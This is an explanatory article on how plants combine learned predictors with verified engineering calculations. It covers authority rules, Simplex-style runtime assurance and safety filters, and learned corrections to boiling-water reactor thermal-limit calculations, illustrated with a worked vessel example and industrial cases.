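# Checking a Learned Predictor Against an Engineering Calculation in Plant Operations

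## How a learned predictor and an engineering calculation are combined

Staff at power stations, chemical works and similar plants use engineering calculations to see how close the plant is to a limit. These are conventional computations based on physics or fixed rules, and they are deterministic, meaning the same inputs always give the same output. Some plants now also get these figures from a learned predictor, a model fitted to data that estimates a plant quantity or proposes an action. The two will sometimes disagree about how much room is left, so somebody has to decide in advance how they relate.

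Most of the documented cases are nuclear. Håkansson and Blackett (2025), in *Application of artificial intelligence technologies and machine learning for nuclear power plants*, a review for the Swedish regulator, list data analysis, risk forecasting, decision support and anomaly detection among the uses of learned models. But the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found in 2025 that most proposed applications were still at the pilot stage (*Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*).

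### The parts, in order

As an example, a hypothetical plant heats a liquid in a steel vessel, and the hottest point of the vessel must not exceed 300 °C.

The first step is to collect sensor readings of the heater's power, the flow of liquid and the temperature at the inlet and outlet. No sensor sits at the hottest point, a difficulty that real plants often have too. The IAEA's safety guide on operating limits recommends limits that staff can measure directly and, where they cannot, tables, diagrams or computing techniques that relate the limiting quantity to something measurable. In the invented plant, the engineering calculation uses the readings to work out a heat balance, which gives 291 °C for the hottest point.

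The learned predictor takes the same readings and gives 284 °C. It was trained on data from test runs in which engineers had fixed a temporary probe at the hottest point. Here the predictor and the calculation run in parallel. In other designs, the predictor takes the calculation's result as one of its inputs and adds a learned correction (an adjustment estimated from data). *A Methodology for Thermal Limit Bias Predictability through Artificial Intelligence* (Tunga, Mueterthies and Nistor, 2026) applies this design to a fuel limit in boiling-water reactors. Because such a predictor starts from the calculation's result, its output is weak evidence that the result is right.

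A component called the comparator then measures the difference between the two outputs, here 7 degrees, and applies the authority rule, which determines which output the plant uses when they disagree. The next step is the decision, in which an operator turns the heat down, a controller moves a valve, or neither makes a change. If the rule rejects the learned output, the plant uses a fallback, which is a trusted value or action such as the calculation's figure or keeping the present valve setting.

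The protection system is separate equipment that shuts the plant down when a limit is crossed, regardless of what the other layers output. It works from fixed settings and plays no role in resolving the difference between 291 and 284.

### Limits, margins and who acts

An operating limit is a value the plant may not exceed in normal running, and engineers set it with margin below the point of damage. Nuclear plants have several such limits, one above another. Under *§ 50.36 Technical specifications* of the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, safety limits protect the physical barriers that keep radioactivity in. An operator who exceeds one must shut the reactor down and may restart only with the regulator's authorisation. The rule also requires automatic protection, set to correct the problem before the plant exceeds a safety limit. In the invented plant, the shutdown setting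 is likewise somewhere above 300 °C, and the temperature that would damage the steel is higher still.

The limits in a plant's technical specifications come from its safety analysis. In an example from training material by the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, the analysis uses a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure), and the technical specifications set the same value as the limit. The IAEA asks operators to allow for the uncertainties of the analysis when they set such limits.

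Margin is the distance between the present value and the limit. No instrument in the invented plant measures the present value, so the margin has to be estimated. It is 9 degrees by the calculation and 16 by the predictor. The 7-degree difference is worth money because a plant with more margin can run hotter or longer. Idaho National Laboratory's *AI Enabled Neutron Flux Calibration And Virtual Calibration In Boiling Water Reactors* (2025) reports that inaccuracies in a reactor core simulator can lead to overly conservative operation. But if the true temperature is 291, as the calculation estimates, the plant does not have the extra 7 degrees of margin.

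The consequences of a wrong estimate also depend on whether the learned layer informs staff or acts on the plant. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the consultancy Adelard wrote for the UK nuclear regulator, distinguishes four levels of autonomy. At the information level, the predictor would show 284 on a screen beside 291 and leave the interpretation to the operator. At the advice level, it would suggest more heat. Under limited control, it would adjust the heater itself within a narrow range, and under full autonomy, it would plan and carry out sequences of actions across the unit. Adelard expects operators to find failures harder to detect and control as autonomy rises. It thinks that at full autonomy a monitor could probably react only after the plant had entered an unsafe state, because nobody can list every sequence of actions beforehand.

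Plants can keep a learned predictor in an advisory role for a long time. The IAEA describes parallel deployment, in which the new system runs alongside the accepted method while the accepted method stays official, so that a failure of the new system has no consequences. It also describes a predictor already in use for estimating moisture carryover, the water that leaves a boiling-water reactor with the steam and can damage the turbine. Staff use the estimates to plan core reloads and schedule operations. A bad estimate can affect the plant only through those plans, so staff have time to catch it.

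### Four authority rules

The table applies four rules to the invented vessel. The last column swaps the two estimates because some of the rules can be told apart only when the predictor's estimate is higher.

| Authority rule | Calculation 291, predictor 284 | Calculation 284, predictor 291 |
|---|---|---|
| (a) A gap above 5 degrees raises an alarm | Alarm, no value chosen | Alarm, no value chosen |
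| (b) The calculation overrules the predictor | 291 (margin 9) | 284 (margin 16) |
| (c) The plant uses the higher value | 291 (margin 9) | 291 (margin 9) |
| (d) The predictor may shift the calculation by at most 4 degrees | 287 (margin 13) | 288 (margin 12) |

Rule (a) refers the disagreement to a person but does not supply a temperature, so the plant still needs a fallback while the alarm is active. The threshold should allow for the normal gap between the two layers. If the calculation is deliberately cautious and normally runs 6 degrees above the predictor, a threshold of 5 would keep the alarm sounding all day, and staff would soon ignore it. The rule also misses errors that both layers share. If both give 284 while the steel is at 296, no alarm sounds. A single bad sensor feeding both layers could cause this, which is known as a common-cause failure.

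Under rule (b), the plant runs on 291 and the predictor does not affect the figure. Rule (c) gives the same result today, but if the two values were swapped, it would keep the plant at 291, while rule (b) would accept 284. Under rule (c), the predictor can therefore only reduce the margin. A false high reading reduces production, but most plants would prefer that to overheating. The higher value is the cautious one only because the danger here is heat. For a quantity with a minimum, such as coolant flow, the plant would use the lower value.

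Under rule (d), the comparator subtracts the calculation C from the predictor's value P, caps the difference of −7 at −4, and adds the capped difference to C, giving 291 − 4 = 287. If the calculation was right, the resulting temperature is 4 degrees too low, which is the largest error the cap allows a bad predictor to cause.

A careful engineer might cover those 4 degrees by lowering the limit to 296. The margin is then 296 − 287 = 9 degrees, the same as the calculation gave by itself, so the correction has made no difference. The correction is useful only if there is evidence that the calculation gives values that are too high, and the cap does not provide that evidence.

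The rules also apply to a predictor that proposes actions. If it proposes more heat and the calculation gives a resulting temperature of 302 °C, the comparator rejects the proposal under rule (b) and the fallback leaves the heater setting unchanged. Engineers call the general scheme runtime assurance, in which an unverified component acts only while its actions pass a safety check by a simpler, verified component.

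Regulators, operators and technologists proposed similar arrangements in an OECD Nuclear Energy Agency exercise about a hypothetical learned system for spotting anomalies in plant data. For high-stakes decisions, they suggested that rule-based layers or physics models could corroborate the system's output, or that the output could serve as a secondary analysis alongside conventional methods, according to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026).

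### Why have both, and how each goes wrong

Adelard points out that if a conventional system could determine the right output for every input, the plant would simply use that system. Here the conventional calculation already exists, so the predictor has to offer something it lacks, such as speed. Simulating a reactor core means solving equations that combine very fast and very slow processes, which requires specialised solvers. *Enhancing Nuclear Reactor Core Simulation through Data-Based Surrogate Models* (2025) presents learned models as faster alternatives. Predictors can also help with forecasting. *AI Enabled Neutron Flux Measurement and Virtual Calibration in Boiling Water Reactors* (2024) describes two models trained on four fuel cycles of plant data. One estimates a neutron detector's present reading from the other detectors, with a typical error of 0.5 on the detector's scale. The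 other has an error of 1.35, nearly three times as large, but it works from core projections and can be used at the planning stage, before any live readings exist. Engineers also often know that the calculation is off, and a model may be able to learn the error if it can be measured and follows a pattern. *Bias and uncertainty estimates for in-core LWR reaction rate distributions* (2026), from the Paul Scherrer Institut in Switzerland, estimates the bias and uncertainty of reactor calculations by comparing them with almost a million measurements from five reactors.

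A learned predictor can fail without any outward sign. Given readings unlike anything in its training data, it still returns a number that looks like any other. The IAEA lists this kind of undetected extrapolation among the inherent risks. The cause may be data drift, a change in plant data that takes the predictor away from the conditions it was trained on. A new fuel design, a change in how staff run the plant, or a sensor that slowly loses its calibration could cause such drift. The nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States, in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), distinguish data drift from model drift, where the model no longer faithfully represents the phenomenon itself.

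Rare conditions also make a predictor less accurate, even without drift. Training improves accuracy most where data are plentiful, so a predictor tends to be most accurate in ordinary operation and least accurate in the unusual states where a limit is most likely to matter. The predictor in the invented example learned from test runs, which did not include running at 299 °C with a half-blocked pipe. Some models output a confidence value with each estimate, but Adelard warns against treating it as a probability or basing reliability figures on it.

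Calculations can also be wrong, and a deterministic calculation with a wrong formula gives the same wrong answer every time. The physics may be too simple. For example, the heat balance for the vessel might assume clean steel and leave out the scale that has built up on the wall. The inputs may also be bad. Idaho National Laboratory mentions an automatic adjustment to detector traces in boiling-water reactors that is sometimes much too large and that the vendor recommended turning off.

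Staff may also apply a calculation outside the range in which it has been validated. One example is the calculation of critical heat flux, the point at which boiling suddenly stops carrying heat away well. *Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Critical Heat Flux Models* (2026) points out that most experiments used single tubes, while reactor fuel comes in bundles of rods, so a method built on tube data is not guaranteed to work for bundles. It also notes that little is known about whether learned models trained on tubes transfer to bundles. If a learned correction is added to the older method, both may therefore be unreliable for bundles.

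Occasionally, a calculation shows when an input is outside its valid range. The steam-turbine simulator in *A multi-domain physical AI agent for operating energy systems* (2026) returns no output when the steam's energy content exceeds 3,900 kilojoules per kilogram. This is inconvenient but much safer than returning a plausible number that could be wrong.

The 7-degree gap between 291 and 284 has several possible explanations, and the comparator cannot distinguish them because it registers the same gap in each case. Scale on the wall may have made the vessel hotter than the predictor's training data would suggest. The calculation may include a safety margin that the real vessel does not need. A flow meter may have drifted, causing errors of different sizes in the two figures.

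There are four views on what the plant should do when the predictor and the calculation disagree. Some people think the calculation should decide, as in rule (b), because engineers can inspect it and know its range. Others would let the learned model correct the calculation, usually within a cap like that of rule (d), because the calculation's errors are costly. A third group would refer the disagreement to a person, which is what rule (a) leads to. Still others doubt that the predictor is worth using and would run the plant on the calculation or on fixed limits alone. Much of the dispute is about whether the predictor and the calculation fail independently, what a check can guarantee when sensors cover only part of the plant, and how much evidence is needed to verify the combined system.

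## The view that the calculation should decide

The first view is that a learned predictor may propose any action, but the plant should carry it out only after a verified calculation has shown it to be safe. This is rule (b) from the vessel example, applied to actions instead of temperatures. Its supporters argue mainly that it reduces the work of verification. Engineers cannot test a large neural network in every state a plant might reach, and retraining it may invalidate earlier test results. Checking the network's output is much less work. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that such a check only has to enforce limits, not meet performance goals. It gets no harder to verify as the controller becomes more complex, and engineers do not have to verify it again when they change the controller.

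A predictor's own confidence value is a poor substitute for the calculation, as Adelard's warning suggests. A second learned model may be no better. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) point out in *GURU* that a model trained on related data may fail on the same inputs. They also think average accuracy is the wrong measure, because an action that is usually right but occasionally breaks a hard limit is unacceptable in a reactor.

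The unverified component can also be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a hard turn over Arizona, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS, a system fitted to the jets less than two years earlier, left the pilot in full control until it calculated that the aircraft was about to hit the ground. It then rolled the wings level and pulled up with less than 3,000 feet to spare. Hobbs and colleagues class this as runtime assurance, with the pilot as the component that nobody can verify.

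### The Simplex architecture

The standard form of the idea is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Sha illustrated the principle with a fast new sorting program that may have bugs. A short piece of trusted code checks the program's output and, if it is wrong, runs bubble sort, a slow method that programmers have proved correct. The user always gets a sorted list and usually gets it quickly. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes Simplex as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

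Checking an action in a plant is harder than checking a sorted list because the check has to predict the result before the action is taken. A program can inspect a badly sorted list without harm, but a vessel may already be damaged by the time a check finds that it has overheated.

Phan, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe the parts. The advanced controller is the unverified one, which in a plant could be a learned predictor that proposes actions. The baseline controller is the fallback. The decision module, a kind of comparator, monitors the plant and chooses between them. Engineers certify the fallback and the decision module in advance and leave the advanced controller uncertified. One cycle runs as follows:

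1. The advanced controller reads the plant's state and proposes an action.
2. The decision module uses a model of the plant to calculate which states the action could lead to before the next decision.
3. If all those states satisfy the switching rule, the action goes to the plant unchanged.
4. If any of them does not, the baseline controller takes over. It may be slower or use more energy, but engineers have verified that it keeps the plant safe. In some designs the advanced controller gets control back once its proposals pass again.

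The design is old, but researchers still build on it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, October 2026) makes a Simplex layer the last line of defence in its proposed scheme for vehicles, drones and robots that use large AI models.

### The switching rule

The switching rule depends on which states the fallback can still recover from, because a plant can be within its limits now and still be impossible to keep there. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, but no driver could stop it in time.

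Let x be the plant's present state, u the proposed action and s the time until the next decision. A state is recoverable if the fallback, starting from there, keeps the plant within its limits from then on. Let R be the set of all recoverable states. Then the rule is:

accept u only if Reach(x, u, t) ⊆ R for every t from 0 to s

Here Reach(x, u, t) is the set of states the plant could be in after time t, allowing for disturbances. The decision module accepts an action only if the fallback would keep the plant within limits from every state the plant could reach before the next decision.

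Phan and colleagues give a slightly looser version, which requires all states during the period to be within limits but only those at the end to be recoverable. That is enough if control can switch only at decision times. The stricter rule also covers the case where an operator triggers the fallback halfway through a period.

To apply the rule to the vessel, suppose the comparator makes a decision every 5 minutes and the fallback is to cut the heater. The fallback in the earlier example, leaving the heater setting unchanged, would not help a vessel that is already warming. After the cut, heat stored in the heater keeps flowing into the steel, so the hottest point rises another 3 degrees before it cools. The vessel is therefore recoverable only at 297 °C or below.

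The calculation gives 291 °C for the hottest point, and the predictor proposes heating at 1.5 °C a minute. After 5 minutes the steel would be at 298.5 °C, which is below the limit of 300 °C. But if the fallback started then, the temperature would peak at 301.5 °C, so the comparator rejects that rate. Heating at 1.0 °C a minute would bring the steel to 296 °C, with a peak of 299 °C, so the comparator accepts this rate.

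| Proposed heating (°C a minute) | Peak, starting from the calculation's 291 | Peak, starting from the predictor's 284 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 299, accept | 292, accept |
| 1.5 | 301.5, refuse | 294.5, accept |
| 2.0 | 304, refuse | 297, accept |
| 2.5 | 306.5, refuse | 299.5, accept |

In the last column, the check takes its starting point from the predictor. The arithmetic is the same, but every proposal passes, including heating that could take the steel to 306.5 if it is really at 291. So the check needs its own estimate of the plant's state, as well as its own model of how the plant responds.

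The calculation's 291 is also an estimate, because the plant is only partly measured. A cautious comparator would start from the top of the uncertainty band. If the band extended 2 degrees on each side, the comparator would start from 293 and reject even 1.0 °C a minute, because the temperature would peak at 301.

The model of the plant can also be wrong. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a safety guarantee derived from a model is invalid if the real system deviates significantly from that model. If the true overshoot were 5 °C instead of 3 °C, the approved heating at 1.0 °C a minute would peak at 301 °C. Engineers can allow for this by giving the model a range of possible responses and approving an action only if it passes for all of them, but a wider range causes the check to refuse more actions.

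### Switching, clipping and tightening

Cutting the heater is drastic when a rate slightly below the predictor's 1.5 °C a minute would be safe. A safety filter instead replaces the proposed action with the nearest one that passes the check. In the vessel, the rate r has to satisfy 291 + 5r + 3 ≤ 300, so the highest rate allowed is 1.2 °C a minute. The filter would lower 1.5 to 1.2 and leave 1.0 unchanged.

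Many filters use a control barrier function. Engineers choose a function h of the plant's state that is positive inside the recoverable region and zero at its edge. For the vessel, h = 297 − T, where T is the temperature of the hottest point. The filter requires

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. This means that h may not shrink faster than in proportion to its present size. In the vessel it limits the heating rate to α(297 − T). With α = 0.2 per minute, the limit is 1.2 °C a minute at 291, 0.2 at 296 and zero at 297. The steel can approach 297 more and more slowly but never passes it, provided the model and the temperature estimate are right.

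A fixed clamp, such as "never heat faster than 1.2 °C a minute", looks similar but ignores the state of the plant. At 296 °C, heating at that rate would lead to a peak of 305 °C. Clamps also serve a different purpose, which Hobbs and colleagues describe as keeping commands within what the hardware can deliver.

Clipping loses less production than switching, but it leaves less room for error. The clipped rate of 1.2 has a predicted peak of exactly 300, so a small error in the model would put the vessel over the limit. A predictor that repeatedly outputs too high a heating rate can also hold the plant at the limit indefinitely, whereas switching would cut the heater and bring the temperature down. Engineers who choose clipping therefore have a stronger reason to build some margin into R.

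Neither method specifies how a learned estimate may affect the check. Under the one-way rule, the estimate may tighten a limit but never relax it. Rule (c) in the earlier table, which takes the higher temperature, works this way. If the calculation gives 291 and the predictor gives 296, the comparator starts from 296 and allows only 0.2 °C a minute. If the predictor gives 284 instead, the comparator still starts from 291.

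The one-way rule is a better form of this view than rule (b). Letting the calculation overrule the predictor protects the plant from the predictor's errors but not from the calculation's. If scale on the wall has raised the steel to 296 °C while the calculation still gives 291 °C, the comparator under rule (b) may allow 1.2 °C a minute, and the steel could reach 305 °C. A predictor that had detected the difference could prevent this under the one-way rule but would have no effect under rule (b). In a plant with both upper and lower limits, engineers have to work out which direction counts as tightening, because too little heat can also be a hazard.

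### Checking the fallback while the plant runs

In classical Simplex, engineers have to prove in advance that the fallback is safe. When the plant's behaviour and limits are linear, they can derive a fallback and a decision module by solving a standard type of matrix problem. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) write in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that there is no direct method for nonlinear systems, and they think this has kept Simplex from wider use. Their version replaces the advance proof with a decision module that checks a complete plan at every step, so the fallback can be as unverified as the advanced controller.

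The method works because the decision module always has a stored plan that has already passed the check. Suppose the vessel is at 291 °C and the stored plan is to cut the heater and leave it off. The predictor proposes heating at 1.0 °C a minute. A second controller turns this into a full plan to heat at that rate for 5 minutes, then cut the heater and leave it off. The decision module simulates the new plan, finds a peak of 299 °C, and stores the plan in place of the old one. The plant then carries out the first step.

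Five minutes later the steel is at 296, and the predictor proposes another 5 minutes at 1.0. Under the new plan the steel would peak at 304, so the decision module discards it and continues with the stored plan, whose next step is to cut the heater. It does the same if the second controller produces nonsense or the simulation takes too long.

The safety proof is a short induction. The plant starts with a safe stored plan, and the decision module replaces it only with another safe plan. Every command therefore comes from a safe plan, regardless of what the two controllers produce. Mehmood and colleagues tested the method on simulated groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks. When the networks flew the aircraft directly, two aircraft collided. With the checks in place, 15 aircraft crossed a circle and stayed 1,500 feet apart.

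Power stations and chemical works would face two difficulties with this method. First, a plan has to end in a state where the plant can stay indefinitely. A drone can land and a car can pull over, but a reactor keeps producing heat after shutdown, so its plan has to include cooling. Second, the decision module needs an accurate predictive model. Mehmood and colleagues do not regard this as a heavy burden because conventional control design also needs such a model. But many engineering calculations in plants only give the present margin. The heat balance for the vessel, for example, gives 291 but does not predict the next 5 minutes. A plant that wants the calculation to decide on actions may first have to build and validate a better one.

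### GURU

The Los Angeles company MSBAI gave an unusually full statement of this view in November 2026, when it described its system GURU. MSBAI holds that an AI "must never decide what counts as safe". In GURU, learned models propose actions, rank them and speed up the search. A rules engine, which applies explicit written rules, then tests each consequential action for consistent units, permitted ranges and hard limits. Finally, a validated reference suited to the application, such as a flow solver, an orbit calculation or a reactor physics code, confirms the result. A high score from the learned model cannot compensate for a broken limit. Large language models make no consequential decisions. They mostly translate the user's request into GURU's internal format, although some also operate engineering software.

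The design for a small reactor shows how this would work in a plant. Rotating drums around the core control its power, and the first layer, a learned model, proposes how far to turn them. A second layer compares the model's predictions with the live state of the reactor and demotes the proposal if the error is above a threshold. The third layer is a simplified physics model that engineers have certified for a stated range of conditions. It would run about 100 variations of the proposed action and check reactivity, fuel temperature and other limits before any command reached the drums. As prediction errors grow, the learned model loses influence and the physics layer uses its most cautious limits, which comes close to the one-way rule.

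Grosvenor and colleagues report their strongest results in computational fluid dynamics, which they used to simulate airflow around aircraft. The share of simulations that reached a stable solution on new aircraft shapes rose from 0.75% to 74%, over 100 cases with one attempt each. About half of the gain came from a new conventional program for generating the simulation grid, which raised the rate to 39% with randomly chosen settings. Learned settings added the rest.

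Removing the written rules from an earlier version lowered a measure of grid quality from 98% to 85%. Removing one of the learned components lowered it by 23 points and removing another lowered it by 18, so all the parts contributed. This is weak evidence about safety, because a bad grid wastes computer time but endangers nobody. In one case more relevant to the argument, a learned model gave a simulation a 90% chance of success, but the simulation failed and the solver exposed the error.

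In the space results, which concern the risk of collisions in orbit, a learned model with a small classifier on top scored 0.628 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A fine-tuned language model scored 0.622, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. Grosvenor and colleagues take the result as a sign that the trustworthy design does not reduce accuracy. However, the test compared learned models with one another and did not compare a system with a veto against one without.

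The most interesting evidence comes from another use of GURU, controlling simulated teams of aircraft, which had no hard check. The distance between aircraft was only one of several terms in the objective the controller minimised. A further stage of training raised the share of successful runs from 56% to 70%, but it also raised the share with a collision from 2.1% to 3.9%. Supporters of the view would expect this from a learned controller without a hard check. The experiment included no version with such a check, so it cannot show how much of the gain in successful runs would have remained with one.

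The evidence for reactors is still limited. The physics code reproduced the measured criticality of HTR-10, a Chinese test reactor, to within 0.06%, and a simplified controller followed power targets in simulation. But Grosvenor and colleagues acknowledge that the gate that would reject an unsafe drum movement is still a research goal. They cite nuclear and aviation regulators in support of the design, but nobody has yet measured how well GURU's veto works on a reactor.

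### Learned controllers in working plants

Google's data centres provide an early industrial case. From 2016 a learned system recommended cooling settings to staff, who found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe its replacement, which controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes, neural networks in the cloud read thousands of sensors and predicted how different actions would affect energy use and temperatures. The system discarded low-confidence actions and those that broke the operators' constraints. It sent the best remaining action to the data centre, where the local control system checked it against its own constraints.

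If the learned system broke a constraint, control passed automatically to a neutral state. Operators could also leave AI control at any time and return to conventional rules. The improvement over the period before AI control, measured in energy use per unit of cooling, grew from 12% to around 30% over nine months.

This is the proposed division of authority in a working facility, and it saved a lot of energy. But Gamble and Gao describe a check against constraints, not a calculation of whether the fallback could still rescue the plant. Cooling faults also usually develop slowly and threaten equipment more than people, so this success is limited evidence that the approach would work in a reactor or a chemical works.

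DeepMind and Google then worked with Trane Technologies, a provider of building-management systems, on live tests at two other facilities. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports energy savings of about 9% and 13%. Reinforcement learning trains a controller by rewarding good results. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the tests as two field experiments, not a lasting rollout. It also distinguishes between two kinds of limit, which matters for any veto. A controller can be built to keep its own actions, such as setpoints, within limits, but it can only predict whether future sensor readings will stay within theirs. The vessel's 300 °C limit is of the second kind.

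The best-documented chemical case is a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, that separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Conventional automatic control could not handle changes in the weather, so operators adjusted two valves by hand. The automation company Yokogawa trained a reinforcement-learning controller called FKDPP on a simulator of the plant, and staff tested it on past and live data. Operators first entered its proposed valve settings themselves, according to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*. FKDPP then controlled the valves directly for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that the project required at least 30 days wholly under AI control.

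After nearly a year of tests, the plant's owner, ENEOS Materials, formally adopted the controller. Yokogawa (2023) reports that steam use fell by 40% compared with manual control and that quality stayed stable through summer and winter. Staff say the controller keeps the liquid level within 5% of its target. The accounts differ a little on how robust one trained model is. According to the 2023 announcement, the controller worked without changes after modifications to the plant, whereas the later account describes a new, more stable version that started in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown. All these results come from the vendor and its customer.

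The column does not follow the Simplex pattern. Yokogawa (2022) attributes the column's safety to the existing interlocks (devices that block an operation unless certain conditions hold), other safety functions and planned responses to a malfunction of the AI. It does not describe a calculation that approves each valve movement. Staff could return to the normal control system at any time. During the 35 days, several operators phoned to ask whether they could stop the AI because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The column ran well without a veto on each action, which suggests that one is not always necessary when the protection system is good and the operators can easily take over. A supporter of the view would still call the lack of a veto a gap in the design.

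Yokogawa has since made the technology a standard product, announcing in *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) that the new version of its CENTUM plant control system, on sale from 19 November, has built-in AI functions. Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), an AI-written news summary, reports that the learned control block runs in the same field controller as the ordinary control loops. Mehmood and colleagues suggest running unverified controllers on separate hardware, so that a crash in one cannot bring down software it shares with others. If Le Fil IA's description is right, a buyer who relies on the ordinary loops as the fallback has reason to ask how the product isolates them from the learned block.

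### Refused actions and lost output

The main drawback of letting the calculation decide is that it will block some good actions. Suppose the predictor is right and the steel is at 284. Heating at 1.5 °C a minute would peak at 294.5, well within the limit, but the comparator starts from the calculated 291 and blocks it. The highest rate it allows is 1.2, when 2.6 would have been safe. If the calculation stays 7 degrees too high, the plant will warm up until the calculation gives 297 and then hold there with the steel at only 290, losing the benefit of those 7 degrees for as long as it runs.

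In Black-Box Simplex, Mehmood and colleagues call a decision module correct if it accepts only safe plans. They note that a module that rejects every plan would meet this definition, so they prove a second theorem about when the advanced controller keeps full control. The theorem requires that each of the advanced controller's proposals be recoverable, that the second controller find a safe plan whenever one exists, and that the decision module accept every safe plan. Checks in real plants will rarely meet the last condition, because engineers make them cautious to cover errors in the model.

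Gamble and Gao write that Google's team also gave up some energy savings for safety and reliability, by deliberately keeping the system within a narrower operating range. The team planned to widen the range as the technology matured. Gamble and Gao do not report how often the local control system refused an action or how many of those actions would have been safe, so nobody outside the company can calculate the energy savings lost to the check itself.

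How much a plant loses by letting the calculation decide also depends on the quality of the predictor. Hobbs and colleagues caution that runtime assurance still requires some confidence in the primary controller. If a poor predictor triggers the fallback half the time, the plant gains little from the predictor. Grosvenor and colleagues recommend reporting the learned model's performance separately from that of the whole system, because a controller can be accurate on average and still make proposals that the check is right to block. A plant could also work out which refused actions would have been safe, whenever later measurements allow it.

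For a reactor, most engineers would probably accept many needless refusals to prevent one serious accident. The trade is less clearly worthwhile where a mistake would ruin a batch of product and the protection system already guards against anything worse. It also gets worse as the calculation becomes more conservative. A calculation that runs 1 degree high uses up little of the margin that the predictor could have offered, but one that runs 7 degrees high uses up most of it.

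## The view that the learned model should correct the calculation

Operators who defer to the calculation also accept its errors. Supporters of the second view object to this when engineers have measured the errors and found them large. If a temporary probe in the invented vessel showed that the heat balance was consistently 7 degrees too high over many runs, these supporters would stop trusting the 291 °C figure, adjust it using the data, and operate the plant on the adjusted figure.

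The best-documented case is fuel planning for boiling-water reactors, where plants already use a learned correction commercially. A later, better calculation uses measurements from the core, so there is a record of how far off the planners' calculation was.

### Thermal limits and the two calculations

In a boiling-water reactor, water boils as it flows up past thousands of fuel rods, which are metal tubes filled with uranium pellets. Thermal limits protect these tubes, called cladding, which contain the radioactive material. Tunga and colleagues describe three limits. The first caps the power per unit length of a single rod. The second, on the critical power ratio, keeps the fuel below the power at which boiling would stop cooling the rods properly. The third caps the power averaged over a horizontal slice of a fuel bundle, so that the core would keep its shape in an accident.

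Their study covers the limit on a single rod. For each position in the core, the simulator calculates

F = highest rod power density ÷ the limit at that position

The plant tracks the largest F in the core, called the maximum fraction of limiting power density. A value of 1.00 means the rod closest to its limit has reached it, and 0.93 means that rod is 7% below it.

No instrument measures F directly. Engineers design a fuel load with an offline calculation, in which a core simulator calculates the power at each position without readings from the reactor, because the new core does not exist yet. Gruenwald, Nistor and Tusar (2022), in *Powering our nuclear fleet with artificial intelligence*, estimate that the whole process, from setting design goals to loading the fuel, takes about a year.

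Once the reactor is running, the monitoring system's online calculation compares the simulator's power map with readings from neutron detectors inside the core and adjusts the map to fit them. A large core has up to 172 fixed detectors, according to slides from Idaho National Laboratory, and staff send a travelling probe past them every few months to recalibrate them. So plants already accept a physics calculation corrected with measurements. The learned correction is meant to estimate the same adjustment before the fuel is in the reactor.

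Engineers call the gap between the online and offline values the thermal limit bias. Part of it comes from the missing detector feedback, as *AI Enabled Neutron Flux Measurement and Virtual Calibration in Boiling Water Reactors* notes. Gruenwald and colleagues also point to the mixture of water and steam in the upper core, because its physics is not fully understood. The bias changes during a fuel cycle, the period between refuellings, and from one cycle to the next, so designers cannot simply add a constant to every offline value. Tunga and colleagues write that no existing method predicts it accurately.

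Designers therefore leave extra margin. If they leave too much, the plant buys more fuel, or more highly enriched fuel, than it needs. Operators may have to move control rods in unplanned ways or reduce power if the margin is too small. Gruenwald and colleagues put the cost of fuel for a two-year cycle at up to $100 million. A bundle typically stays in the core for three cycles, so a planning mistake can affect output for six years.

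### What Tunga and colleagues found

Tunga and colleagues had data from 11 fuel cycles of one large reactor. Their convolutional network, a type of model developed for images, takes three-dimensional maps of the offline values of F and the offline power in the core. It shrinks the maps in three stages to pick up patterns that extend over large parts of the core, then expands them and outputs a corrected map of F. Training adjusts the network to bring this map closer to the online one. Designers care most about the highest value in the corrected map.

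They ran five experiments. Each held out one of the five most recent cycles for testing and used the others to train the network and choose its best version. The table gives the errors in the highest F, measured against the online calculation.

| Test cycle | Mean error, offline | Mean error, corrected | Worst error, offline | Worst error, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0344 | 0.0095 | 0.0737 | 0.0363 |
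| B | 0.0288 | 0.0099 | 0.0739 | 0.0372 |
| C | 0.0393 | 0.0103 | 0.0881 | 0.0448 |
| D | 0.0514 | 0.0161 | 0.0917 | 0.0341 |
| E (unfinished) | 0.0445 | 0.0081 | 0.0805 | 0.0401 |

The correction helped in every cycle, cutting the mean error by 72% on average and the worst error by 52%. Margin has to cover large errors as well as average ones, so the 52% figure is more relevant to a designer.

If the online value must not exceed 1.00, a designer who wants to cover the largest offline error in the table, about 0.092, would aim for an offline value of about 0.91. The largest error after correction is about 0.045, so the designer could aim for a corrected value of about 0.955. The hottest rod could then run at roughly 5% more power with the same apparent safety. Both margins may be slightly larger than necessary, because the table gives only the size of each error, and an estimate that is too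 high wastes fuel but does not take the plant over the limit.

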